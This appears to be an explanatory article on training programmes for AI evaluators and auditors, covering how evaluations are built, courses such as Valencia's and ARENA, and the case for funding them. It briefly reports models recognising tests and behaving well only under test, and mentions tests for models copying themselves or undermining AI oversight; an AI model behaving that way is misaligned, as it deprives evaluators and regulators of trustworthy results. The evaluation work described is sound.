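# Training programmes for AI evaluators and auditors: who they train and how they are justified

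## What AI evaluators and auditors do, and what training them is meant to change

AI evaluators design and run structured tests, called evaluations or "evals", of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how it affects the people who use it. AI auditors, who are meant to be independent, carry out audits, in which they assess an AI system or its developer against stated criteria and report their judgement, often using evaluators' tests. Since about 2023, philanthropists, universities, non-profits and certification bodies have set up courses that teach one job or the other. These courses are a form of field-building, which aims to enlarge or improve a field through training, money, institutions or networks rather than by doing research.

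Some courses prepare people to test frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Exact definitions vary, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. Other courses prepare people to examine systems already used in ordinary institutions, such as software that ranks job applicants.

### One evaluation, from question to report

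If a government wants to know whether a new AI model would help an inexperienced person attack a power company's computers, running a test is a small part of the work. Apollo Research, which builds safety evaluations, estimated in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that running tests accounts for about a tenth of the total effort and cost. It added that one good suite of tests can occupy a small research team for months.

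An evaluator's first step is to decide what to measure and why, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union develop common testing methods. Evaluators cannot safely stage an attack on a power company, so they need a substitute task and a reason to think that performance on it reflects performance in a real attack. The degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure is called construct validity. At the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, the reason for trusting a substitute task comes from a risk model, which sets out how something an AI model can do could lead to real-world harm. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that performance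 varies greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area is not enough to determine how much a model would help in the others.

*Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how the institute writes open-ended questions that typically draw answers of 100 to 400 words. A question should be written from the point of view of the person in the risk model, here a novice with a novice's misconceptions, though in their experience questions often sound like an exam. If the answer is on a web page or in the model's training data, the question may test only memory. Each question also needs grading guidance that separates correct, partly correct and incorrect answers, and a small mismatch between question and guidance can spoil both. For example, if the guidance requires two items out of five, the question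 has to ask for two. The institute usually collects trial answers from people or AI systems two or three times, revising as it goes, before it finalises the set.

The evaluator then tries to draw out the best performance the model is capable of, which is called elicitation, so that a low score reflects the model and not the test. This can mean rewording prompts, training the model further on similar tasks, connecting it to software tools, or getting round the safeguards that make it refuse. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that anyone can reach 100 per cent by pasting the answers into the prompt. An evaluator makes a subtler version of the same error by adjusting prompts on the questions that later produce the published score. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it recommends splitting the questions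 into separate sets, with two to five questions for a first look, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and a final 20 to 30 per cent that the evaluator doesn't use until the tuning is over.

For scoring, the institute typically generates five answers to each question and averages the grades. This produces far too many answers for experts to mark, so a second language model does most of the marking. Experts, usually with doctorates in the subject, check it by grading a sample by hand, about 50 answers per question set when the system under test is new. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how well the graders agree, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically see 0.75 to 0.90 on finished sets, which is good agreement but leaves some answers in dispute.

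Evaluators also need a human score to compare with the model's, and human performance is hard to measure too. When the institute paid volunteers a base rate per answer plus a bonus for each correct one, some gave short wrong answers to hard questions and moved on. A baseline like that makes people look less capable than they are and the model more alarming.

Evaluators read transcripts before trusting these scores, because the model may have found the answers online or in a solution file left in the test environment, or may have misread the instructions. Interpreting the scores is even harder. A high score that survives these checks shows that the model can do the tasks, but a low score might have been higher with more skilful elicitation, and Apollo Research admitted it had no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried". Apollo also struggled to turn its results on o1-preview, a 2024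 OpenAI model, into firm recommendations for the developer, even though the results were noteworthy.

Finally, the report goes to people who use it to make decisions. A developer can respond by strengthening safeguards or delaying a release, and by 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had voluntary policies that tied such choices to evaluation results. A regulator may want the report too, since the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risk. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, also lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the people who use evaluation reports. Few of these readers can check the statistics themselves, so members of the International Network agreed that the main findings should make sense to non-specialists,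 according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

An evaluation gives its readers evidence, but weaker evidence than a certificate would. The AI Security Institute says that it never endorses the safety of a particular model, and that its tests give governments an empirical basis for deciding whether to intervene.

### Benchmarks, red-teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations and audits

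The example above is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would make serious harm easier, such as attacking a network or helping to build a biological weapon. People often confuse this kind of evaluation with three other activities.

- A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks that allows comparison between systems under constant conditions.
- Red-teaming is a deliberate search for weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a systematic hunt for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, often by looking for inputs that induce bad behaviour.
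- An audit sets evidence against criteria and reaches a judgement. It can cover a whole company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to see governance records and interview staff as well as test models.

These types of work overlap in practice, because a benchmark can measure a dangerous capability and an audit can include red-teaming. Another type of test, the human uplift study, measures a model's effect by comparing people who attempt a task with an AI model to people who attempt it without one. These studies come closest to measuring how using a model affects people, but they are slow and expensive, and researchers seem to run few of them. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 125 papers by approach and classed 57 per cent as benchmarking, 10 per cent as safety evals and about 3 per cent as studies of real-world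 impact. They picked papers for variety rather than at random, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the field.

### Two lineages

Benchmarking in AI goes back to the 1980s, but the work that the new courses teach has two more recent sources. The first is the auditing of deployed algorithms, which developed in the later 2010s around systems that score and sort people. A central question in these audits was whether a system treats some groups worse than others.

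Testing of frontier models for dangerous capabilities began around 2022, prompted by concern about large language models in particular. Burden and colleagues treat a 2022 red-teaming paper by Deep Ganguli and colleagues as the typical case. Work in 2023 addressed how to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities in general and whether language models could replicate themselves.

Governments became involved in November 2023, when, at the Bletchley Summit, a number of countries and the leading AI companies recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Britain's new AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, made an evaluation process for those models its first milestone. The international network followed in November 2024, originally as a network of AI safety institutes. Before these bodies existed, frontier evaluation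 had no public employer with a standing need for staff who could do it.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

One of the two lineages developed in response to present harms, the damage that AI systems already do in use, such as discriminatory hiring decisions. The other developed in response to catastrophic risk, the possibility of very large, perhaps irreversible harm from AI through misuse or loss of human control. Much of the disagreement over evaluator training is about which of these deserves funding.

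Some risks fall under both headings, and cyberattack is the clearest example. Brundage and colleagues note that criminals and state actors already misuse AI systems, and the AI Security Institute lists cyber offence, along with chemical and biological misuse, among the areas where harm could be particularly large. A model that helps a thief empty a small firm's accounts is a present harm, but the same skill used against an electricity grid could do far more damage. An evaluator might use many of the same tasks to test for either.

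### The chain from training to harm

Every justification for training evaluators and auditors, whichever harm it starts from, rests on a chain of five links:

1. A person goes through the training.
2. That person does evaluation work they would not otherwise have done, or does it better.
3. A better evaluation results.
4. A developer, buyer or regulator decides differently because of it.
5. Harm falls.

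Participants in a training programme can produce evaluation work that they would have done anyway, or that does not improve later evaluations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), for example, sets out 33 guidelines for uplift studies and came out of a project with mentors and participants in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, a research training programme. The paper is evidence that someone in the programme did evaluation work, but it does not show whether the participants would have written something similar without the programme, or whether anyone has run a better trial because of it.

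A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. A course that admits people who were already on their way to an evaluation job can have excellent placements and a counterfactual effect close to zero. One way to estimate the effect is to follow applicants rejected just below the admission line and compare them with those admitted just above it, since the two groups should be similar.

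Even if training changes how an evaluator works, the evaluation can still go badly for reasons that have little to do with the evaluator's skill. Outside testers need access to the model, and the AI Security Institute says that good work requires a version without the usual refusals and enough time before release. A shortage of labour can also limit an evaluation. SWE-bench, a widely used set of 2,294 software problems, contained a significant number that were underspecified or impossible to solve, which made the reported scores misleading. An attempt to fix it required hiring many software engineers to check samples by hand. This shows a real need for trained people, but also that a few well-taught graduates would not have been enough.

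There is some direct evidence that evaluations influence decisions. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes found safety issues, which developers then fixed. This is encouraging, but the institutes are established and have privileged access, and a new graduate at a small non-profit may have neither the access nor the standing. Commercial pressure also makes such influence harder. Brundage and colleagues describe companies' safety teams being pressed to narrow their scope or sign off early, and Apollo Research expected developers to contest evaluations more as the results had more serious consequences for them.

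Even a changed decision may not reduce harm. Developers test their safeguards before release, yet Apollo observed in 2024 that users got past them within hours or days in almost every recent case. Some of what evaluators learn could also increase risk. Elicitation is a dual-use skill, because a person who can draw the best performance out of a model for a safety test can also use that skill to make a product more capable. In the worst case, work that mainly advances capability or reputation is presented as progress in safety, which critics call safetywashing.

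Training reduces harm only if every later step also succeeds, so modest odds at each step produce low odds overall. If each of the four steps after the training succeeded half the time (an invented figure, for illustration), one trainee in sixteen would end up reducing harm. That could still be good value, because a single decision about a widely used model affects a very large number of people, or it could be a poor use of money if the same funds would do more elsewhere.

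Disagreements about these programmes often concern different links in the chain from training to safety. The claim that evaluators are scarce is about whether the work would get done without new trainees. The dispute over whether one course can prepare people for both frontier testing and audits of hiring software is about how good the resulting evaluations are. Sceptics who deny that evaluator training is safety work can accept that it leads to more and better evaluations, and still doubt that better evaluations change what developers do or make anyone safer.

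## Programmes for evaluators of frontier models: what they teach and whom they admit

In 2026, people who wanted to learn how to test frontier models could apply for a four-month academic course, a five-week bootcamp or a free course that expected at least a hundred students. They could also learn by producing a piece of evaluation work, in a one-day competition or over a longer period with a mentor. These programmes cover different parts of an evaluator's job. They also admit different people, which affects how much the training can achieve.

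### An academic course: Valencia

The International Programme on AI Evaluation: Capabilities and Safety ran from February to May 2026, mostly online, and ended with a week in Valencia, Spain. According to UPV, the city's technical university, the driving force behind the programme is José Hernández-Orallo, a UPV professor who works on measuring intelligence in living things and machines.

The timetable in ValgrAI's *The world's first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation* adds up to 150 hours, with 90 online for lectures, networking and activities, 20 for hands-on courses and 40 for a week in Valencia. Graduates receive an Expert Diploma worth 15 European (ECTS) credits, a quarter of a full-time year. One credit usually stands for 25 to 30 hours of work, so the diploma implies a total of 375 to 450 hours, more than half of them outside the timetable. That total roughly fits the organisers'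 advice to applicants to set aside about 20 hours a week. ValgrAI, which issues the diploma, is a non-profit foundation of the regional government, companies and the region's five public universities, according to the Generalitat Valenciana's *Valgrai*.

The syllabus has ten modules:

1. Introduction to AI evaluation
2. AI architectures, including large language models
3. Metrics and experimental methods
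4. Benchmarks, leaderboards and competitions
5. Red-teaming
6. Construct-based evaluation, which tries to measure the abilities behind a score
7. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings
8. Evaluations of alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) and of control (whether safeguards hold if it doesn't)
9. Governance, policy and regulation
10. Societal impacts of AI in real-world use

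Each module combines teaching with a small project, so that students practise with the tools that working evaluators use.

Construct-based evaluation is probably the least familiar item on the list. Most benchmark results are averages, and an average depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If one model gets 60 per cent on an easy set of questions and another gets 60 per cent on a hard set, their scores are equal but their abilities are not. Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, offers a way round this. Item response theory, which Hernández-Orallo has applied to AI since at least 2019, places the difficulty of each question (b) and the ability of each test-taker (θ) on a single scale. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is:

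1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50 per cent chance of getting it right. The chance rises to about 88 per cent if its ability is two units higher than the difficulty, and falls to about 12 per cent if it is two units lower. Evaluators estimate ability and difficulty from a large table of right and wrong answers. They can then compare models that were given partly different tests, or predict how a model will do on a question it has not been tested on.

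Government testers already use item response theory. In May 2026, the evaluation arm of the American standards agency NIST used it to judge that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest*, from a monthly newsletter that Hernández-Orallo founded. The model was competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported but did less well on questions the agency had held back. One weakness of the method is that it assumes a question that is hard for one test-taker is hard for the others too, whereas AI models can solve very difficult problems while failing at some that people find trivial.

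Evaluators have a practical reason to learn mechanistic interpretability. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only under test will produce falsely reassuring results. The AI Evaluation Digest reports that, to counteract this, Apollo Research and AVERI, an AI auditing institute, have called for outside evaluators to have access to the internals of the models they test. Evaluators would need interpretability skills to use that access.

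The programme also includes modules on governance and societal impacts. ValgrAI advertises its combination of technical and policy teaching as unique, and promises students "the panorama" of the field. This breadth limits how deeply the programme can cover each subject. If the organisers divided the 110 hours of online and hands-on work evenly, each module would get eleven hours, including the time for networking.

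Teachers came from universities including Cambridge, Stanford, Princeton and two in Beijing, and from organisations that do or commission evaluations, such as the EU AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Google DeepMind. Some also taught people outside the course, in open seminars run by the organisers. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* invited its readers to watch the first two, by Tom Dietterich on estimating uncertainty and Joel Leibo on evaluating systems in which several AI agents interact.

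The organisers aimed the course at graduate students and at people who may end up in decision-making positions, including technical researchers on AI safety teams. More than 600 people applied for 40 places, according to *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026), a doctoral student's account of taking part. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, paid for everyone's tuition, and for their travel and accommodation for the week in Valencia, but not for visa fees or insurance. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American non-profit, provided administrative support.

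Free tuition removes one barrier for decision-makers, but 20 hours a week for four months is a large commitment for anyone who already runs a team or a regulator's office. The organisers have not published a breakdown of the cohort by occupation, so it is unclear how many decision-makers attended.

It is also unclear how many people finished. The AI Evaluation Digest described "a 30+ cohort" completing its projects in the final week. Some of the original 40 may have dropped out or been unable to travel, or the editors may have chosen a cautious round number. There is no public count of diplomas, so the 40 places give only an upper limit on the number of graduates.

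The capstone project, which started before the Valencia week, was meant to give students experience of a whole evaluation. Small teams designed and carried out an original study with a mentor, and the organisers hoped for publishable work. Only one presentation from the final week seems to have a public description. Mason-Williams presented research showing that large models differ in their behavioural tendencies, and that these differences correlate with their performance on reasoning tasks. An evaluator who gives every model the same prompt may therefore underestimate some of them.

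This research came from AgentGuard, a collaboration with Microsoft Research that Hernández-Orallo also lists among his own projects. Placing students on their professors' projects is common at universities and can be a good way to learn, but it makes the presentation weak evidence that the course produces research nobody would have done otherwise.

The organisers called the 2026 edition a pilot and planned to turn it into a full master's degree the following academic year. The master's does not appear to have opened. In July 2026, Hernández-Orallo's web page still listed the existing programme as running, with no mention of a degree. The only public hint of a second edition is an invitation on ValgrAI's page to "join the next cohort", without dates.

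### A bootcamp: ARENA 8.0

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) trains people to do the programming and experiments that AI safety research requires. Its eighth edition ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several AI safety groups share. The fourth of its five weeks covered evaluation. The three earlier weeks covered the basics of neural networks (optional), how language models work internally, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The last week was for projects and career advice.

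On a normal day, ARENA participants had a morning lecture and then worked through programming exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. Every evening they filled in a two-minute form, which ARENA used to pair them with people they worked well with.

The evaluation week covers much of the sequence a working evaluator follows. The aim is to build tests of dangerous capabilities and alignment, some using multiple-choice questions and others requiring the model to carry out a task.

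Participants learn to build threat models of the kind the AI Security Institute uses to decide which tasks are worth testing. For example, an evaluator worried about an attack on a power company has to decide whether the attacker lacks knowledge, time or skill before choosing what to ask the AI model.

**Question generation.** Participants first learn to send prompts to a language model from their own programs, because thousands of questions are too many to type into a chat window. They then build a pipeline in which a language model writes the test questions. Typically, the evaluator gives the model a description of the property to measure and a few good examples, the model drafts many more, and a second round of prompts scores the drafts so that the program can discard the weak ones. This is far cheaper than hiring experts, but it can repeat the same mistake, with variations, in hundreds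 of questions.

**Inspect** is a free software library for running evaluations. The AI Security Institute maintains it, and other testers can use it too. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model answers, and a "scorer" that grades the result. Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can run the same questions on a different model, or change the prompting without changing the grading.

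**Agents.** An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. Participants build one and then improve its scaffolding, which is a large part of elicitation. Scaffolding is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

**AI control.** ARENA added material on this subject to the week in 2026.

Participants were less happy with parts of the evaluation week than with earlier weeks. They often found the exercises less polished and said it was harder to tell whether their work was on track. Some wanted more explicit guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. This is a serious gap, because an evaluation's credibility depends on these judgements. Without them, an evaluator may report a difference between two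 models that is only noise. The Valencia programme gave metrics and experimental methods their own module, but a single week that also has to cover software and agents leaves much less room for them.

ARENA's two main admission criteria are technical aptitude, especially in Python, and an apparent likelihood of pursuing AI safety rather than general AI development. The second criterion exists because the skills ARENA teaches are dual-use, as its organisers acknowledge.

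It is hard to know how well such a rule works, because applicants can guess what the interviewer wants to hear and may change their minds after they are admitted. ARENA relies partly on where it advertises, using AI safety mailing lists and the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, so that most applicants already know something about the subject. This lowers the risk of training people for the wrong job, but it also raises the share of participants who would have gone into AI safety without the course. Eight of the 26 people who finished were already in AI safety work or fellowships when they arrived, and ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme.

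Selection took about seven weeks, with an application form in late February, a coding test and then interviews in April. Of 571 applicants, 27 (fewer than one in twenty) started and 26 finished. ARENA gives two figures for the number it accepted, 30 offers in one place and 35 people selected in another. Eight of the 35 could not attend, which would leave the 27 who started.

Of the 26 people who finished, twelve held doctorates or were working towards them, eight were at master's level and six at bachelor's level. ARENA counted eight people in AI safety, eight doctoral students, two other full-time students, one software engineer, one cybersecurity practitioner and six people in other occupations. Earlier editions had attracted more mid-career software engineers, while this one drew many academics who hoped to leave fields such as epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Participants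 came from the UK, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina, and seven were women.

Coefficient Giving supports ARENA as well, and the programme housed its participants in London for the five weeks.

### A large free course: Monoid

Both programmes turned away more than nine applicants in ten. In its *Announcement*, Monoid AI Safety Hub, a group in Moscow, expected 100 to 150 people on a free course in Russian, more than the Valencia and ARENA cohorts combined. The course was to run from 14 March to 21 June 2026, online and in person. It was the group's seventh course on AI safety and its first specifically about evaluations.

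The course has five weeks of study and five weeks of projects. During the study phase, participants complete weekly programming notebooks, mostly using Inspect, and take quizzes. They also keep a research journal explaining the conceptual and technical choices they made in the notebooks.

The journal reflects Monoid AI Safety Hub's approach to the subject. Its organisers were partly inspired by *We Need a Science of Evals*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Jérémy Scheurer, and they think current evaluation practice could be much better. They want students to ask what a test measures, why evaluators measure it that way and what assumptions the evaluators are making. Writing down why a question belongs in a test gives students some practice in the kind of judgement that ARENA's participants wanted more help with. How much they learn presumably depends on whether someone competent reads the journal, which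 is harder to arrange for 150 students than for 26.

The project phase has the same difficulty. Each participant works under a mentor, who may be an engineer or researcher in evaluations or a related area of AI safety. The mentor proposes a project, or the participant works on one from a public list of more than a hundred open problems. Monoid AI Safety Hub intends the projects to be useful in themselves as well as for learning. If students worked in groups of five, the course would need enough mentors for 20 to 30 groups. Small selective programmes avoid this problem by admitting few people, but they leave out many who might have done well.

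The organisers expected to fill 100 to 150 places before the course began, so the figure is not a count of trained evaluators, and people can easily join a free online course and then drop out. But a course like this reaches people whom a programme in English would miss, and someone with a job or a family can take it without moving to London for five weeks.

### Sprints and mentored research

A sprint gives people a few hours to produce something that evaluators might use. *AI Evaluations*, from the London non-profit Arcadia Impact, invited people to spend a day designing tests for the UK institute's bounty programme, through which the government sought new evaluations and agent scaffolding from outsiders. There were 60 places, and 49 people registered.

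The morning had two hours of workshops. Michael Schmatz of the institute spoke about its evaluation strategy, and Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, spoke about good practice in evaluation design. Participants then had four and a half hours to work, alone or in teams of two or three, before judges awarded prizes from a pool of £3,400.

The tests were to address three risks: that an AI model might compromise the way people develop and check AI systems, that it might copy itself and adapt without human help, and that it might acquire resources that would make it dangerous. An afternoon is too short to build and validate such a test, so participants had to submit a design for one. The institute decided separately whether to accept each design, so winning a prize on the night did not mean that anyone would run the test.

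Arcadia Impact welcomed people without technical skills, asking only for a basic understanding of frontier AI. It particularly wanted people who knew about national security, chip manufacturing, digital forensics, security engineering or consumer finance, as well as people with experience of training models. This suits the task because an evaluator testing whether a model could obtain money, for example, needs to know what checks a bank would apply, which a strong Python programmer may not know. The sprint let specialists from other fields contribute without first spending weeks on machine learning. It provided little training, and someone with no other preparation would have left without having run an evaluation.

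Mentored research takes much longer and teaches mainly through one piece of work. MATS, a research programme in AI safety, pairs participants with experienced researchers, and those who choose evaluation work on a real problem instead of following a syllabus. Such arrangements can produce work like the guidelines for uplift studies from the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. Participants encounter difficulties that exercises leave out, such as a badly posed question or a result that disappears when someone checks it. But two participants with different mentors may learn almost entirely different things, and a person who spends months on one method may never encounter the others.

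People can attend these types of programme one after another. ARENA's project week included a careers talk by Matthew Wearden of MATS, and some of its participants had just finished other research fellowships. Several programmes may therefore count the same person, so adding up their graduates could overstate how many evaluators the field has gained.

### How the programmes compare, and who is missing

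MATS does not appear in the table, because it is a general research programme in which evaluation is one possible subject.

| | Valencia programme | ARENA 8.0 | Monoid course | Arcadia sprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 150 scheduled hours over four months | Five weeks full-time, one of them on evaluation | Five weeks of study and five of projects | One day |
| **Price** | Free, including travel and housing for the Valencia week, but not visa fees or insurance | No fee published; housing provided | Free | No fee listed; meals provided |
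| **Places** | 40 | 27 started, 26 finished | 100 to 150 expected | 60, of which 49 filled |
| **Entry requirements** | Graduate level, or a present or likely future role in decisions about AI | Python, a coding test, an interview and a likely career in AI safety | Russian; no technical threshold announced | Basic understanding of frontier AI |
| **Content** | Ten modules, from statistics to regulation, and a team project | Machine learning for safety research, with a week of building evaluations | Concepts behind evaluations, Inspect and a mentored project | Two workshops and one evaluation design |
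| **Credential** | Expert Diploma, 15 ECTS credits | None announced | None announced | None; cash prizes |
| **Funder** | Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving | None named | None named |

Only the Valencia programme offers an academic credential. Its organisers argue that academic credentials help to inform decision-makers. A diploma might matter more to a government department that has to justify whom it hires than to a research group that can look at an applicant's code.

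Two of the four programmes depend on the same funder, so a change in Coefficient Giving's priorities could affect both. The Valencia, ARENA and Monoid courses all introduce students to Inspect. Hobbhahn spoke at both ARENA and the sprint, and Monoid's organisers drew on his writing. This overlap makes it easier for graduates to work together, and those who join the AI Security Institute will already know its software. It also means that if the usual way of doing evaluations has a flaw, students in London, Valencia and Moscow are all likely to learn it.

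Of the four programmes, only ARENA has a detailed public account of its participants, so any conclusion about who is missing rests mainly on data about 26 people. That account lists no African countries, and India is the only Asian one. Mason-Williams describes the Valencia cohort as global but does not list countries, and the fact that some teachers came from two Beijing universities is little evidence of where the students came from. Monoid makes this training available to Russian speakers. Someone who speaks neither English nor Russian well would struggle to take any of these courses.

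The most noticeable gap in participants' backgrounds is expertise in the dangers that evaluators test for. ARENA had one cybersecurity practitioner among its 26 participants, although hacking is one of the main subjects of dangerous-capability evaluations. Its epidemiologists and neuroscientists bring useful knowledge, but they had to pass a coding test to get in, which would have excluded a microbiologist or power-grid engineer who can't program. ARENA mentions no lawyers or social scientists, although the six people in its "other" category could include some. The Valencia syllabus has more to offer both groups, and Mason-Williams says it drew on psychometrics and the study of how people use computers as well as on AI and statistics.

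Many of ARENA's participants were academically senior, but only four had worked as professional software engineers for more than a year. None of the four programmes reports having trained officials who decide how to act on evaluations, although Valencia's organisers had such people in mind and some may have been among its 40 participants.

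## The case for training evaluators to prevent catastrophe

The main argument for paying for courses such as Valencia's and ARENA's begins with promises that developers and governments have already made. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. AI developers and governments have tied decisions about safeguards, release and further training to what models can do.
2. Those arrangements protect people only if somebody can tell when a model has become capable enough to trigger them.
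3. Existing evaluations are too few and too weak for that.
4. Better evaluations require more people who know how to design, run and interpret them.
5. Training programmes produce such people, who would otherwise have done something else.

If all five claims are true, training evaluators makes catastrophe less likely. Because a catastrophe would be so bad, even a tiny reduction in its probability could justify spending a lot of money. The published case comes largely from Apollo Research and Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). It is much stronger on the first three claims than on the last two.

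### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific action if a model reaches a stated level of capability. For example, a developer might promise to improve its security, or to stop training more powerful models until it has better safety measures. In a 2025 request for proposals, Open Philanthropy explained why such promises appeal to people who disagree about how AI will develop. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help to build a weapon sees little burden in a promise that applies only if it does, and someone who expects that to happen next year gets a safeguard. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

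OpenAI acted on a commitment of this kind in July 2026. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it treated all three models in the new family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and applied matching safeguards to each. It judged that none reached the High level for AI self-improvement.

Laws now rely on evaluations too. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, lists the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the 2026 American defence authorisation act among the measures that poor evaluations could undermine. These laws matter because voluntary promises are a weak foundation. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's post announcing its request called the developers' safety frameworks "safety-washing". The post's author replied that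 developers were not the main audience for evaluation results, and that voluntary frameworks shouldn't govern releases in the long term.

An if-then commitment can fail if a test either understates or overstates what a model can do. If the test understates it, the developer releases the model without the promised safeguards. If the test overstates it, the developer delays the release without protecting anyone, and will probably trust the next result less.

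Even evaluators with exceptional access can struggle to tell whether a model has passed a safety threshold. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the findings to mean that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Outsiders can't fully check her interpretation because the public version leaves out some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about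 risk.

### Too few tests, and too weak

In *We Need a Science of Evals*, Apollo Research described evaluation as "much more an art than a science". Its main evidence was that trivial changes to a test can change the result. One study it cited found that formatting alone could move some open-source models' scores by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had found that relabelling the options in a multiple-choice test from (A) to (1) could shift accuracy by about five points. Even a shift that small could matter if a developer had promised extra safeguards at a hypothetical threshold of 60 per cent, because the same model might score 58 or 63 depending on how the options were labelled.

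Apollo compared AI evaluation to aviation. Early in the twentieth century, aviation pioneers were mostly trying to get aircraft to fly reliably. Informal norms followed between about 1920 and 1950, and statistical analysis began to back safety standards only after about 1960. If AI evaluation were as mature, an evaluator could say, for instance, that a bad outcome has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in normal use. Apollo thought tests of dangerous capabilities were still at the first stage.

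One commenter thought this set the bar too high, because a single test in which a model copied itself across the internet and designed a bioweapon could change policy without any mature science behind it. That is a fair point about positive results, but a search that finds nothing proves much less. The commenter's argument also suggests training somewhat different people, who are good at getting a model to show what it can do and have less need for advanced statistics.

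In *The Evals Gap*, Apollo Research turned from the quality of evaluations to their number. It had not done a survey, but its impression from conversations with developers, academics and government testers was that no area of risk had nearly enough evaluations and that the existing ones could only spot-check. Some tests could not be built yet because nobody had settled what they should measure. For example, the EU's AI Act referred to "high impact capabilities" that had not yet been specified, and Anthropic was still defining its next set of thresholds.

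Apollo expected the gap to widen. A more capable model can do more things, each of which may need a test. It can also do longer and more complicated tasks, and tests for those take more time to build.

Open Philanthropy took a similar view. It began its request by saying that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". It offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for work on three problems: tests that were too easy or did not address catastrophic risks, an immature science of evaluation, and outside testers' limited access to models. It wanted tasks that would take world-class experts days, because existing tests were quickly becoming too easy for new models. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, first came out, frontier models scored under 2 per cent. By the time of the request, OpenAI was reporting 25 per cent for its o3 model.

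Open Philanthropy had already made $25 million in grants under an earlier request for benchmarks by the time the request closed in July 2024. The British and American government institutes used some of the resulting benchmarks to test new models before release. According to Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, which repeats someone else's analysis, 68 per cent of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had recorded for 2024 went to evaluation and benchmarking.

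Since then, advocates of this case have put more emphasis on access. In *Evals projects I'd like to see*, a personal post from March 2025, an Open Philanthropy staff member wrote that many strong benchmark proposals had come in, and that the neglected opportunities were in the science of evaluation and, above all, in access and security for outside testers. In a talk late that year, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo said that evaluations "just provide much lower signal now" because models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. By May 2026, Apollo and AVERI were warning that, without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon be unable to verify claims that a model will stay under human control.

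### What went wrong with measurement in 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The curve resembles the item response formula taught in Valencia, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

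P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon.

To estimate h, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than h, including many that the model fails. In 2026 it began to run out of tasks that models fail. In January METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them took a human eight hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to eight hours or twenty. On 8 May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

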